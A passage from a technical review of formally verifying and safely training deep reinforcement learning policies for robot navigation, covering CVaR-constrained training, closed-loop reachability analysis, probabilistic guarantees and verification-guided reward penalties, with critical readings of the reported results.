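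Ordinary tests can also miss violations completely. In the grid task, Corsi and colleagues tested 25 policies for 500 episodes each, about 120,000 actions per policy, without a collision. ProVe still found unsafe inputs for all 25. When the team started runs near those inputs, the policies collided in about 1% to 2% of cases. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for five policies that had completed 100 random trials without a collision.

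A policy that passed its tests can still make dangerous mistakes, though the results bound how often it makes them under the test conditions. How often the robot would crash elsewhere depends on how often it gets close to the inputs that trigger those mistakes, which a verifier cannot determine.

### Risk-constrained training and output bounds

VIA, the method in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, checks a policy around the states it visits. It also trains the policy to avoid rare but dangerous runs.

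Conventional constrained training limits the average cost, which can hide a few very bad runs. VIA instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. For a total cost C per run and a level α, this is

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / (1 − α) }

With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of runs. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 50 in the tenth. If the limit is 10, the policy's average cost of 5 meets it, but its CVaR of 50 does not.

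VIA builds on TD3, which trains a policy with continuous actions and uses two critics to estimate its return. VIA adds a network that predicts the whole distribution of future costs. The policy also takes a cost budget as input, which starts at a value u and shrinks whenever the robot comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle. During training, VIA adjusts u towards the cost that only a tenth of runs exceed.

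After training, VIA takes the states from recorded runs and allows each sensor reading to be wrong by up to 0.01. The tool POLAR then computes guaranteed limits on the robot's speed and turning rate by passing the possible values through the network, representing them at each layer by a polynomial plus an error interval. In simulation, the limits were on average only 0.019 metres per second apart for speed and 0.087 radians per second (about 5° per second) apart for turning rate.

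This guarantee covers the network's output, not the robot's path. To judge whether a state is safe, VIA simulates nine combinations of the lowest, middle and highest speeds and turning rates for one control interval each and checks for collisions. The paper calls this a sampled test and "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". An action between these nine could still cause a collision, and because the test restarts at each recorded state, it does not follow an error from one step to the next. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

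Another gap in the check is that POLAR always uses the starting value of the cost budget, even for states late in a run. If the budget has changed by then, as it does in training, the limits apply to a different input from the one the network receives.

The experiments used a simulated TurtleBot 3 in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, and then a physical Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot. The safety rate is the share of visited states that passed the nine-action test. RCPO limits only the average cost, and plain TD3 has no safety constraint.

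| Policy | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, simulation | 76.7% | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% |
| RCPO, simulation | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA, simulation | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| VIA, physical robot | 90.0% | 8.0% | not given | 99.2% |

VIA had the best success, collision and safety rates of the seven methods in the simulation. RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate, and the paper concludes from this that verification reveals risks that the average cost does not show. This is weak evidence, because the difference in cost is much smaller than the variation between training runs (about 1.5 for both methods).

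The safety rate is also a flawed measure of safety because it averages over all visited states, so a long safe stretch can outweigh the few states just before a crash. Plain TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO, yet its safety rate was higher. Even in VIA's simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states counted as safe.

The 500 trials on the physical robot show the same weakness. The paper treats the nearly identical safety rates in simulation and reality as a sign that the safety margins carried over, although collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. It attributes the lower success rate to physical deployment, including sensor noise and motor delays. The check simulates ideal motion, so it would not detect late responses to commands.

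## Can a whole journey be verified, and not only one decision?

A policy can satisfy every single-step property and still crash, because it may bring the robot into a state from which no action is safe. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall and can only accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, or half a metre from 1 metre per second. A property might require the policy to brake whenever the wall is within 0.3 metres. A policy that always obeys could still reach that distance at 1 metre per second, and the robot would then hit the wall at about 0.63 metres per second despite braking fully. It needed to brake earlier, at a distance that the property does not cover.

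How much this matters depends on the robot. The Turtlebot of Amir and colleagues can always turn on the spot, so it always has a safe action among stationary obstacles. The robot of Corsi and colleagues moves constantly and can trap itself in a narrow dead end. The opposite error is also possible, since a verifier may return SAT because of inputs that the robot never encounters, given the policy's earlier decisions.

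### The closed-loop problem

Verifying a journey requires a description of the closed loop, meaning the policy together with the robot and surroundings that its actions change. It has four parts:

- a set of initial states, where a state gives the robot's position, heading and perhaps speed
- a motion model f, which gives the next state: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)
- a sensor model g, which gives the readings in each state: oₜ = g(sₜ)
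- the policy π, which chooses the action: aₜ = π(oₜ)

Verifying a whole journey means proving that, for every initial state and every step t up to a horizon T, the state sₜ is not a collision.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, add a second requirement, that every trajectory reaches a goal region within the horizon. This would also rule out the endless turning that Amir and colleagues checked for. Their motion model is

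next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is the current state, F describes how the system moves by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B translates that output into motion, ε is a bounded disturbance and δ is the length of a time step. The network here receives the state itself, so the formula contains no sensor model.

The horizon is finite because, for many systems of this kind, no program can correctly determine in every case whether an unlimited run ever reaches a given state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) lists several such undecidability results, including one for recurrent networks of ReLU neurons.

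Some proofs cover journeys of any length. They use a set of states that contains every initial state and no collision states, and show that every decision made inside the set keeps the robot inside it. For the braking robot, the states at least v²/2 metres from the wall form such a set, provided that the policy brakes at the set's edge. Barrier functions describe such sets with a formula, and can also be used to correct a robot's actions at run time.

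### Moving a set of states forward

Reachability analysis follows all the initial states at once. Each step of the journey repeats the same calculation:

1. Use the sensor model to bound the readings that the robot could receive anywhere in the current set of states.
2. Pass these bounds through the network to bound the action.
3. Use the motion model to find a new set that contains every possible next state.
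4. Check whether the new set overlaps an obstacle, and start again from that set if it does not.

The result is sound because each set contains every state the robot could be in. But each set is usually somewhat too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

For example, suppose a robot drives along a corridor whose walls are 1 metre to either side of the centre line. A tiny policy takes the robot's offset from the centre, e, and outputs the correction u = ReLU(−e) − ReLU(e), which always equals −e. In one step the robot makes half of this correction, so its new offset is e + 0.5u, or half the old one. Plain intervals don't record how u depends on e. If e lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so does u, and the calculation therefore includes a case where a robot at 0.2 moves another 0.1 away from the centre.

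| Step | True offset | Offset according to intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.2 m | ±0.2 m |
| 1 | ±0.1 m | ±0.3 m |
| 2 | ±0.05 m | ±0.45 m |
| 3 | ±0.025 m | ±0.675 m |
| 4 | ±0.0125 m | ±1.0125 m |

After four steps the robot is within 1.25 cm of the centre line, but the intervals extend past the walls and the proof fails.

Linear relaxation does better because it expresses u in terms of e. In this example, it gives exactly the true offsets when the slope α of the lower lines is set to 1, but the estimate stays at ±0.2 metres at every step when α is set to 0. Li and colleagues show how to do this with alpha-beta-CROWN by giving it the policy and the motion model as one function and applying the bounds step by step.

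Turning adds another source of error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a verifier has narrowed an obstacle's position relative to the robot to a square 2 cm wide. When the robot turns by 30°, the square appears to rotate, and an upright square that encloses it must be 1.37 times as wide. After twelve such turns the robot is back at its original heading and the true square is still 2 cm wide, but a verifier that draws a new upright square after every turn ends up with one about 84 cm wide.

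Many tools, including POLAR, limit this growth with Taylor models, which are polynomials with error intervals. They also split the initial set into pieces and follow each piece separately, which gives tighter results but multiplies the computation.

*Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measured how a longer horizon affected a simulated Turtlebot 3. The program POLAR-Express computed the set of reachable positions every 0.2 seconds, and a backup controller took over whenever this set touched an obstacle. Extending the horizon from 10 to 30 steps raised the backup controller's share of the journey from 27% to 32% and lengthened the journey from about 78 seconds to about 89. Part of this was useful caution, since the robot reacted to obstacles earlier, but Yang and colleagues also attribute premature switches to accumulated over-estimation of the reachable set. Longer horizons also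 took more computing time, which made it harder to finish each computation within 0.2 seconds.

The network in that experiment took the robot's position and heading as input. The robot obtained them by matching its lidar scans to a map of the arena, so the verifier needed no model of the lidar.

### Without a map, the next reading is unknown

A mapless policy receives lidar readings, and without a map, the next reading cannot be computed from the robot's position. It cannot be computed from the current readings either, because they can miss obstacles between the beams. In the set-up of Amir and colleagues, the beams are 30° apart, so at a distance of 1 metre the gap between neighbouring beams is about 52 cm, which can easily contain a chair leg.

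Suppose the beam 30° to the robot's left detects no obstacle within 1 metre. If the robot moves forward 5 cm, the beam shifts sideways by 2.5 cm, which may be enough to hit a chair leg 30 cm away. The reading would then fall from at least 1 metre to 0.3 metres in a single step, so a sound bound on the next reading has to allow almost any value. After one or two steps, the set of possible readings is so large that following the robot gives the verifier almost no information.

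The loop checks of Amir and colleagues avoid the problem because their robot only turns on the spot, by exactly the angle between two beams. For journeys that include forward steps, researchers have fixed the surroundings in advance so that the verifier can calculate every sensor reading from the robot's position.

### A lidar robot in a known room

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) assumes a flat workspace with straight-edged obstacles at known positions. If a wall stands at x = 4, a beam pointing straight at it reads 4 − x, and a beam at 45° to the first reads (4 − x)/cos 45°. Both readings are linear functions of the robot's position as long as each beam hits the same wall.

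The method therefore divides the workspace into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge. With 8 beams and 8 obstacle corners, there are 111 regions. With 298 beams and 12 corners, there are 142,487, which took 87 seconds to compute.

The verifier then takes pairs of regions and checks whether the policy could move the robot from some point in the first to some point in the second. Within a region, the readings, the motion and each case of a ReLU are all linear, so a solver can decide this exactly. Finally, the method marks every region that contains an obstacle as unsafe. It then marks every region from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. A robot that starts in any of the remaining regions never collides, however long it drives.

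This guarantee is stronger than one with a finite horizon, but Sun and colleagues have to assume that the robot's motion is linear and that the lidar always points in the same direction, as on a drone that never turns. The method may also miss some safe starting points, because it treats a whole region as unsafe if even one point in it could lead to an unsafe state.

Computing time is another obstacle. For one region and a network with a single layer of 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive neurons were possible, and the solver found them in under three seconds. With two layers and 182 neurons, the search took about three and a half hours. It took equally long with three layers and 62 neurons, so depth matters as well as size. These experiments timed the separate stages of the method and did not involve a physical robot.

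### A racing car in a known hallway

A year later, in *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) at the University of Pennsylvania verified a policy that steers a car, then tested it on the real car. They used the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, in a square circuit of hallways with right-angled corners. The policy receives only lidar readings and outputs a steering angle of up to 15° to either side. The throttle is constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

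The motion model describes the car's position, speed and heading. The sensor model finds which wall each beam hits, then divides the distance to that wall by the cosine of the beam's angle to the perpendicular. Small errors in heading can therefore change the reading a lot when a beam hits a wall at a shallow angle. If the wall is 0.4 metres away, a beam at 84° reads 3.83 metres and a beam at 85° reads 4.59, a difference of 76 cm. For a beam pointing straight at the wall, one degree changes the reading by less than a tenth of a millimetre. Near a corner, a beam might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities separately.

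The car starts somewhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, which covers 70 decisions and takes it around the first corner. The property to verify is that it never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. The tool Verisig translated the network into the same kind of equations that describe the car's motion, so the reachability program Flow* could handle both.

Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 cm wide to keep the over-estimation small enough, which required 40 or 100 separate proofs. With 21 beams, they verified 7 of 12 policies. Each policy took between 42 and 115 hours of processor time, calculated by multiplying the average time per piece by the number of pieces. With 41 beams, one policy passed on 98 of 100 pieces, and the other two runs had not finished after 24 hours. They could not verify any policy with 61 beams,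 and the full scan has 1,081. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the motion and sensor models took most of the rest.

The team then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 policies, first with most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and then with the hallway unmodified. The table gives the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall. DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms.

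| Policies | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The runs with covered surfaces show that the car usually behaves as the model predicts when the lidar works properly. Ivanov and colleagues also conclude from them that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour. But policies without a proof were safe about as often (45 of 50 runs) as verified ones (64 of 70), so the proof did not distinguish better policies from worse ones. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered much more than the proof, and one verified policy crashed in all ten runs.

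The proofs assume that every lidar beam returns the distance to a wall, so these crashes do not contradict them. On the real car, a beam that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the lidar then reports open space. When the team removed five beams near the corner in simulation, the same verified policy completed 24% of runs safely, while two verified TD3 policies completed 75% and 83%.

Adding a small random error to each reading models this fault poorly, because the error blurs the distance to a wall, whereas a reflection makes the wall disappear. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses a nominal model of the same car with uniform noise on each of 21 beams. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the missing beams as adversarial noise and compares the model's scans with real ones taken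 from the same positions.

### Reachability tools in 2025 and 2026

Akinwande and colleagues divide current tools into two families. Propagative tools such as CORA, POLAR and CROWN-Reach propagate a set of states forward one step at a time. Combinatorial tools such as OvertPoly encode the policy and the motion as a mixed-integer program. This preserves more of the connections between the policy and the motion but becomes too slow for large networks.

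Their own tool, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to the whole journey. It makes one copy of the network and the motion model for each time step and joins the copies into a single graph. It bounds each ReLU between the usual pair of lines. It encloses each curved part of the motion model, such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading, between two surfaces made of flat pieces, then replaces each surface with a single linear function whose slopes it can tune. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER either splits a neuron into its two cases or cuts the range of a state variable and fits new functions on each side.

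All the steps are in one graph, so the bounds on a late state still depend on the initial state, and the errors that ruined the corridor example have less chance to build up. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, aim to make reachability analysis fast enough for a robot to use while it plans. Their tool, DiffReach, combines Taylor models for the motion with CROWN for the networks. It has handled systems with up to 72 state variables and has guided a physical robot that pushes a T-shaped block. It can also penalise large reachable sets during training, which makes the networks easier to verify. The motion model may be a trained network too, but the guarantee then applies only to that network's predictions, and the real block may move differently.

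ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition, compares closed-loop verification tools every year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which five tools worked on 12 benchmarks with neural networks as controllers, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues) covers the next round. But Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard multi-step benchmarks for reinforcement-learning policies an open problem, because the motion, the uncertainty and the requirements over time are all hard to model.

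The controllers in CLIPPER and DiffReach receive the system's state or an estimate of it, so verifying a lidar policy with either method would still require a model of the robot's surroundings.

### Probabilities instead of a worst case

A worst-case proof fails if a single trajectory could end in a collision, however unlikely. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a collision is. The requirement can be a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the robot never collides and eventually reaches the target". The model checker translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the requirement the robot has met. It then pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the environment model. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original,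 which makes long journeys intractable to verify.

Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler requirement, that the system avoids failure for a fixed number of steps. Their method, MOSAIC, assumes that the environment is known and deterministic and that the only randomness comes from faults in the robot's actuators. In their experiments, the system carries out each action twice with probability 0.2. A robot 8 cm from a collision that chooses to move forward 5 cm would then crash with probability 0.2, although a single move would be safe.

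MOSAIC divides the initial states into boxes and splits each box into parts where the policy always chooses the same action. It applies the motion model to each part, once for the normal action and once for the repeated one, and records the probability of each outcome. The resulting Markov decision process gives an upper limit on the probability of failure from each box, but it grows quickly. For a simulated pendulum with only two state variables, seven steps required about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after further splitting, and about 50 minutes.

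Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify stochastic policies trained with PPO without making them deterministic. Action probabilities vary across the states in a box, so the method records a range for each action's probability and assumes the worst combination. It again requires a known, deterministic environment, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of action.

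Over-estimation affects these results too. In one task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Using large boxes and merging states that lie inside earlier ones, the method took 29 minutes to show that the probability of a collision within seven steps was at most 62%. For the same policy, it took 152 minutes with finer splitting, no merging and octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of variables, and lowered this bound to 3.1%.

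Even 3.1% gives a misleading impression of safety if the horizon is short. The cars can start as little as 3 metres apart, and the rear car can drive at up to 32 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If the initial states include every combination of these values, the rear car may be closing in at 4 metres per second and need 8 metres to match the other car's speed. From a gap of 3 metres, it crashes after about 0.84 seconds, whatever the policy does. The 3.1% limit can be correct only if the seven steps end before that crash.

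### Guarantees from sampled runs

Even when the environment's behavior can't be modeled, it may still be possible to sample runs from it. The bound on the collision rate after 1,000 successful test runs is a simple guarantee based on such runs. It covers whole journeys and requires no model of the motion or the lidar, but it does not show which situations are dangerous.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled runs to find a region of states in which the policy behaves safely. The method labels each run as safe or unsafe as a whole, so the requirement can depend on a property that can't be measured from a single state, such as a vehicle's average speed. It then uses these labels to fit a function that is positive on the region considered safe. The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence,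 that the probability of a violation lies between two limits.

The two limits correspond to a strict region and a larger, more lenient one. The evidence is weakest for states inside the larger region but outside the strict one. A generative network trained on the states seen so far produces new states of this kind, and the policy trains further on them. In simulated tasks, this narrowed the gap between the limits more effectively than adding random disturbances or random exploration.

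Prashant and Easwaran assume that all initial states are safe and that the sampled runs have the same distribution as the runs after deployment. The second assumption, which they call trivial, is hard to meet for a mapless robot, which may enter a building with glass doors or narrow corridors that the simulator never produced.

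## Can violations be used to train a safer policy?

Only two of the 780 policies that Amir and colleagues trained passed every check, so choosing among finished policies discards most of them. Marchesini and colleagues instead use the violation rate during training. Their policy earns less reward whenever it enters a region where it would often choose a forbidden action. In an arena not used in training, it collided about a third as often as an ordinary PPO policy, though it still violated its safety properties in large parts of the regions those properties cover.

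### What a collision signal leaves out

Marchesini and colleagues object that, if the cost is based only on collisions, training provides no information about danger until the robot collides. Constrained methods such as LPPO also train a network to predict future costs, and that network needs many collisions to predict them well.

A collision also gives no direct information about similar situations. If the robot hits an obstacle after driving forward from 4 cm away, the signal does not mark a forward step from 3 cm as dangerous. The network may generalise from one case to the other, but this is not guaranteed. A task-level property covers both distances, and a program can test the policy on the whole region the property covers without moving the robot.

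### Reward minus violation

The training objective is to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Z]

where r is the ordinary reward and Z is a penalty. The reward is 1 for reaching the target. On every other step it is the reduction in distance to the target, minus a small constant that favours short paths. For the cost penalty, Z is 1 after a collision. For the violation penalty, Z is an estimate of how often the policy would choose a forbidden action in situations like the current one, so it lies between 0 and 1. This needs no cost threshold, no multiplier and no second network to predict costs.

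The program computes the violation penalty in four steps:

1. Find all the properties whose preconditions contain the current state.
2. Draw m random inputs from each of these preconditions.
3. Run the policy's network on all of them.
4. Count the inputs for which the forbidden action scores highest, and divide by the total number of inputs drawn.

Suppose the robot has one obstacle close in front and another close on its left. Its state then satisfies the preconditions of two properties, "do not go forward" and "do not turn left". With m = 100, the program tests 100 inputs for each property. If the policy would go forward on 60 of the inputs for the first property and turn left on 20 of those for the second, the penalty is 80/200 = 0.4. This estimate is fast to compute and, on average, close to the rate that ProVe computes.

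At each unsafe state, the program generates an extra property that forbids the action the robot has just taken, with a fixed-size box around that state as the precondition. Every collision therefore matches at least one property. But the generated property forbids only one action, and several may be unsafe in a tight corner, which is partly why Marchesini and colleagues keep the hand-written properties. The number of properties matching each unsafe state grew during training, which they take as a sign that the remaining mistakes happened in such corners.

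### Results in an unseen arena

The training arenas measured 4 by 4 metres and contained either fixed boxes or cylinders that moved at constant speed towards random positions. In the main experiments, the lidar detected the obstacles but the robot could drive through them. This makes safe behaviour harder to learn, because the robot earns reward for moving closer to its target, even through an obstacle.

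The test arena measured 6 by 6 metres and had fixed and moving obstacles of various shapes. The table gives averages and standard deviations for the best policy from each training run. The last column is the average number of collisions divided by the average number of targets reached.

| Training method | Targets reached | Collisions | Collisions per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
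| PPO, cost penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
| PPO, violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| LPPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

The violation penalty did better than the cost penalty on both measures. LPPO collided about as often as the policy with the violation penalty but reached only a third as many targets, so it probably had few collisions because it got little done. Plain PPO reached the most targets, but some of its lead may come from driving through obstacles, which a real robot could not do. Even the best method collided more than twice per target, so these results support the violation penalty as an improvement on other training signals but don't show that it makes a robot safe.

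The same method also worked on a simulated drone, using only generated properties with boxes of size 0.05. It achieved the best balance of reward and cost, while LPPO had difficulty keeping the cost below its threshold of 20. The violation penalty lost one of its advantages here, because a property existed only after the drone had done something unsafe. The benefit must therefore have come from something else. It may come from testing the states around each mistake, or from the size of the violation penalty, which shrinks as the policy improves, whereas the cost penalty stays the same for every unsafe step.

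### What the formal check found

Marchesini and colleagues then used ProVe to compute the violation rates of the finished policies. They print values such as 0.25 without a unit, which could mean 25% or 0.25%. The first reading is almost certainly right:

- They define the violation as a ratio of two volumes, so 0.25 is a quarter of the region.
- Averaged over the three properties, the violation penalty lowers the printed values by 0.033 with fixed obstacles and 0.043 with moving ones, compared with the cost penalty. They report improvements of about 2.2% and 4.6% at the end of training. Differences of 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points fit these figures, but differences of 0.03 and 0.04 points do not.
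- Marzari, in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, works through an example in which one violation in two samples gives a value of 0.5.

The caption of a similar table in the CROP paper labels the values as percentages, but the same definition applies there, so the caption is probably a mistake. The table below converts the values to percentages of each region.

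| Training method | Fixed: forward | Fixed: left | Fixed: right | Moving: forward | Moving: left | Moving: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 25% | 49% | 50% | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| PPO, cost penalty | 27% | 50% | 44% | 32% | 4% | 8% |
| PPO, violation penalty | 23% | 46% | 42% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| LPPO | 19% | 43% | 55% | 8% | 11% | 18% |

The violation penalty has the lowest average violation rate in both arenas, but LPPO has lower rates on three of the six properties: forward and left with fixed obstacles, and forward with moving obstacles (8% against 22%). LPPO did not learn to navigate effectively among moving obstacles, so its low forward rate there may only mean that the robot seldom drives forward.

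With fixed obstacles, the two penalties differ by two to four points on each property. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty from averaging ten training runs, so they are weak evidence that one penalty produces better decisions than the other.

The violation penalty also barely changed the rates with fixed obstacles compared with plain PPO. The penalty's design may explain this. For a hand-written property, the count covers the whole region, so the penalty in a given state is the same whichever action the robot takes there. PPO receives the penalty as a number and does not calculate how to change the weights to reduce it. Training therefore favours staying out of the region or leaving it quickly, and improves the choices inside it only indirectly. A robot trained this way could collide far less often while its violation rate stays high.

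### Does the penalty leave the best policy unchanged?

Marchesini and colleagues argue that penalties, unlike constraints, do not exclude any policies and so may leave the best policy for the original task unchanged. They exempt navigation in a footnote, because safe policies have to steer around obstacles.

The theorem they cite, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, applies to reward adjustments of a particular form. If Φ assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′ does not change which policy is best. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state, not the policy. The violation penalty does not have this form, so its terms do not cancel.

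Penalties can change which policy is best, but a policy that is best for the plain reward and never incurs a penalty remains best, because penalties can only lower the scores of the others. In the arenas with intangible obstacles, however, the shortest path may lead through an obstacle and still score highest under the plain reward. A penalty is useful there because it can make the detour score higher.

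The violation penalty also breaks the assumption, in a Markov decision process, that the reward for a step depends only on the states and the action. The penalty depends on the policy's current weights as well, so the same step can earn different rewards at different stages of training. Marzari tried to correct this by adding the policy's action probabilities and the current training step to the network's input. The corrected version learned more slowly and performed worse over the training period, so later experiments used the uncorrected one.

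### Do fewer violations mean fewer collisions?

Marchesini and colleagues state that a lower violation value translates into fewer collisions. The ranking of methods in their results is consistent with this. In the test arena, plain PPO collided most, followed by the cost penalty, LPPO and the violation penalty, and the average formal violation rates follow the same order for both training arenas.

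The CROP experiments are a strong counterexample because the policy with lower violation rates had a much higher cost. Marzari and colleagues trained one policy with a violation penalty based on hand-written properties and another with a cost penalty. Measured with ProVe over five properties, the violation-penalty policy's average violation rate was 37% with moving obstacles and 38% with fixed ones, compared with 43% and 52% for the cost-penalty policy. In an unseen arena, however, the violation-penalty policy had an average cost of 84.9, compared with 2.4 for the cost-penalty policy, although they reached almost the same number of targets (8.2 and 8.4). LPPO also had higher violation rates than the violation-penalty policy, but its cost was only 2.1.

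Part of the gap may come from how the arena counts collisions. An episode continues after a collision, so a robot stuck against an obstacle can add to the cost at many steps. But a real robot should not get stuck either, and the violation rates did not predict this.

Some published collision figures count sampled inputs on which the network would have chosen an unsafe action, although no robot was in those situations. Marzari and colleagues convert a reduction of 5.87 percentage points in the sampled violation into 11,740 fewer collisions by multiplying it by 200,000 sampled inputs. Marchesini and colleagues make the same kind of conversion but describe the results more accurately, as 1,320 and 2,760 fewer unsafe decisions.

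### Putting a real verifier into the loop

ProVe is far too slow to replace sampling at every training step, because at 157 seconds per check, a million steps would take about five years. But a verifier does not have to run that often. A hundred checks spread over the training would take less than four and a half hours.

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, which alternates between training and verification. After several rounds of training updates, it tries to prove every property. If it succeeds and the training has converged, it stops. Otherwise it changes the reward and resumes training.

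A SAT result alone gives little information about how to change the reward, so Reintrainer searches for the strictest version of the property that the network satisfies. For example, if the property requires an output above 0, the verifier might prove that the output always stays above −5 and, after more training, above −2. The network still fails the original property, but the gap has shrunk from 5 to 2.

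The change in reward depends on this gap and on how deep inside the property's region the agent was when it acted. The reward falls if the action violates the property and rises if the action satisfies it. Unlike the violation penalty for hand-written properties, this adjustment depends directly on the action taken. Reintrainer also measures how strongly each input affects the network's output near the region's edge, and gives more weight to the more influential inputs.

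Yang and colleagues tested Reintrainer on six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, using seven networks. All seven networks trained with Reintrainer were proved to satisfy their properties. Only three did so after ordinary training, and only three with Trainify, an earlier system that also alternates training and verification. Reintrainer's average reward equalled that of ordinary training for three networks and was higher for the other four, but most of these gains were small compared with the variation between test episodes.

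These tasks are easier to verify than mapless navigation because their states consist of only a few numbers and their safety properties are narrow. One property, for example, forbids a car moving right at high speed at the bottom of a valley from accelerating left. A policy can satisfy such a rule everywhere, but broad navigation properties may be impossible to satisfy in dead ends, so the loop might never finish. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that verification is slow and that properties covering several steps require a model of the environment.

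They also state that their reward adjustment leaves the best policy unchanged. If so, it cannot enforce a property that the best policy violates. It can speed up learning or favour a safe policy among equally good ones, but where safety and reward conflict, the loop could produce a safe policy only by stopping at one that is not the best for the task.

### Newer ways to combine training and verification

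*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) builds reachability analysis into the training loss. The bounds are differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust the network to tighten them. PPO gets no such information from the violation count. The aim is a policy that a fast, approximate verifier can check while the system runs. In simulation, the trained policies steered a quadrotor and a unicycle (a simple model of a wheeled robot) to their goals while avoiding unsafe states. Like other reachability methods, this one requires a model of the robot's motion and, for a lidar policy, a model of the room.

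*SPoRt* (2025) starts from a base policy that is already safe and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. If no action becomes more than α times as probable as under the base policy, any run of T decisions becomes at most α^T times as probable, so the probability of a violation grows by at most the same factor. For α = 1.01, this factor is about 2.7 after 100 decisions but about 145 after 500, so on long journeys the new policy must stay close to the base policy. The user sets the acceptable probability of a violation, and a looser limit allows better task performance.

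In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) start some training episodes in areas where the agent previously violated a requirement, so it practises the situations it handles badly. The share of these episodes decreases over time. The researchers then use formal verification to measure how well the finished policy meets the requirement. Across hundreds of training runs on walking robots, power networks and navigation, agents trained this way performed better and needed fewer interactions to learn. Marzari and colleagues suggest in their 2026 survey that maps of a policy's unsafe regions could guide further training in a similar way.

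The table compares these methods by the check they use, the guarantee they offer and their effect on performance.

| Method | Check | Guarantee | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation penalty | random samples during training, about 0.05 seconds each time | none from training | 7.7 targets, against 10.0 for plain PPO |
| Reintrainer | full verification between rounds of training | all properties proved, if the loop ends | equal to or slightly above ordinary training |
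| Chaudhury and colleagues | approximate reachability bounds throughout training | bounds on the modelled system's behaviour | met its goals in simulation |
| *SPoRt* | comparison with a safe base policy | a limit on the probability of a violation | falls as the limit tightens |
| ε-retrain | formal verification after training | a measured violation rate, with no set limit | better than the training methods it extends |

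A simpler option is to train with a cost constraint and verify afterwards. Marzari describes this for a simulated robotic endoscope that navigates the colon. The policy receives the camera image as 16 brightness values, and four properties forbid steering towards a bright edge, which indicates a nearby wall. Of 300 policies trained with LPPO, three satisfied all four properties, while no policy trained with plain PPO did. Three successes are too few to show that the constraint made the difference, but they did yield a verified policy. The experiment used a large pool of candidates, starting with 5,000 trained policies.

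## Where do properties come from when nobody can write them all?

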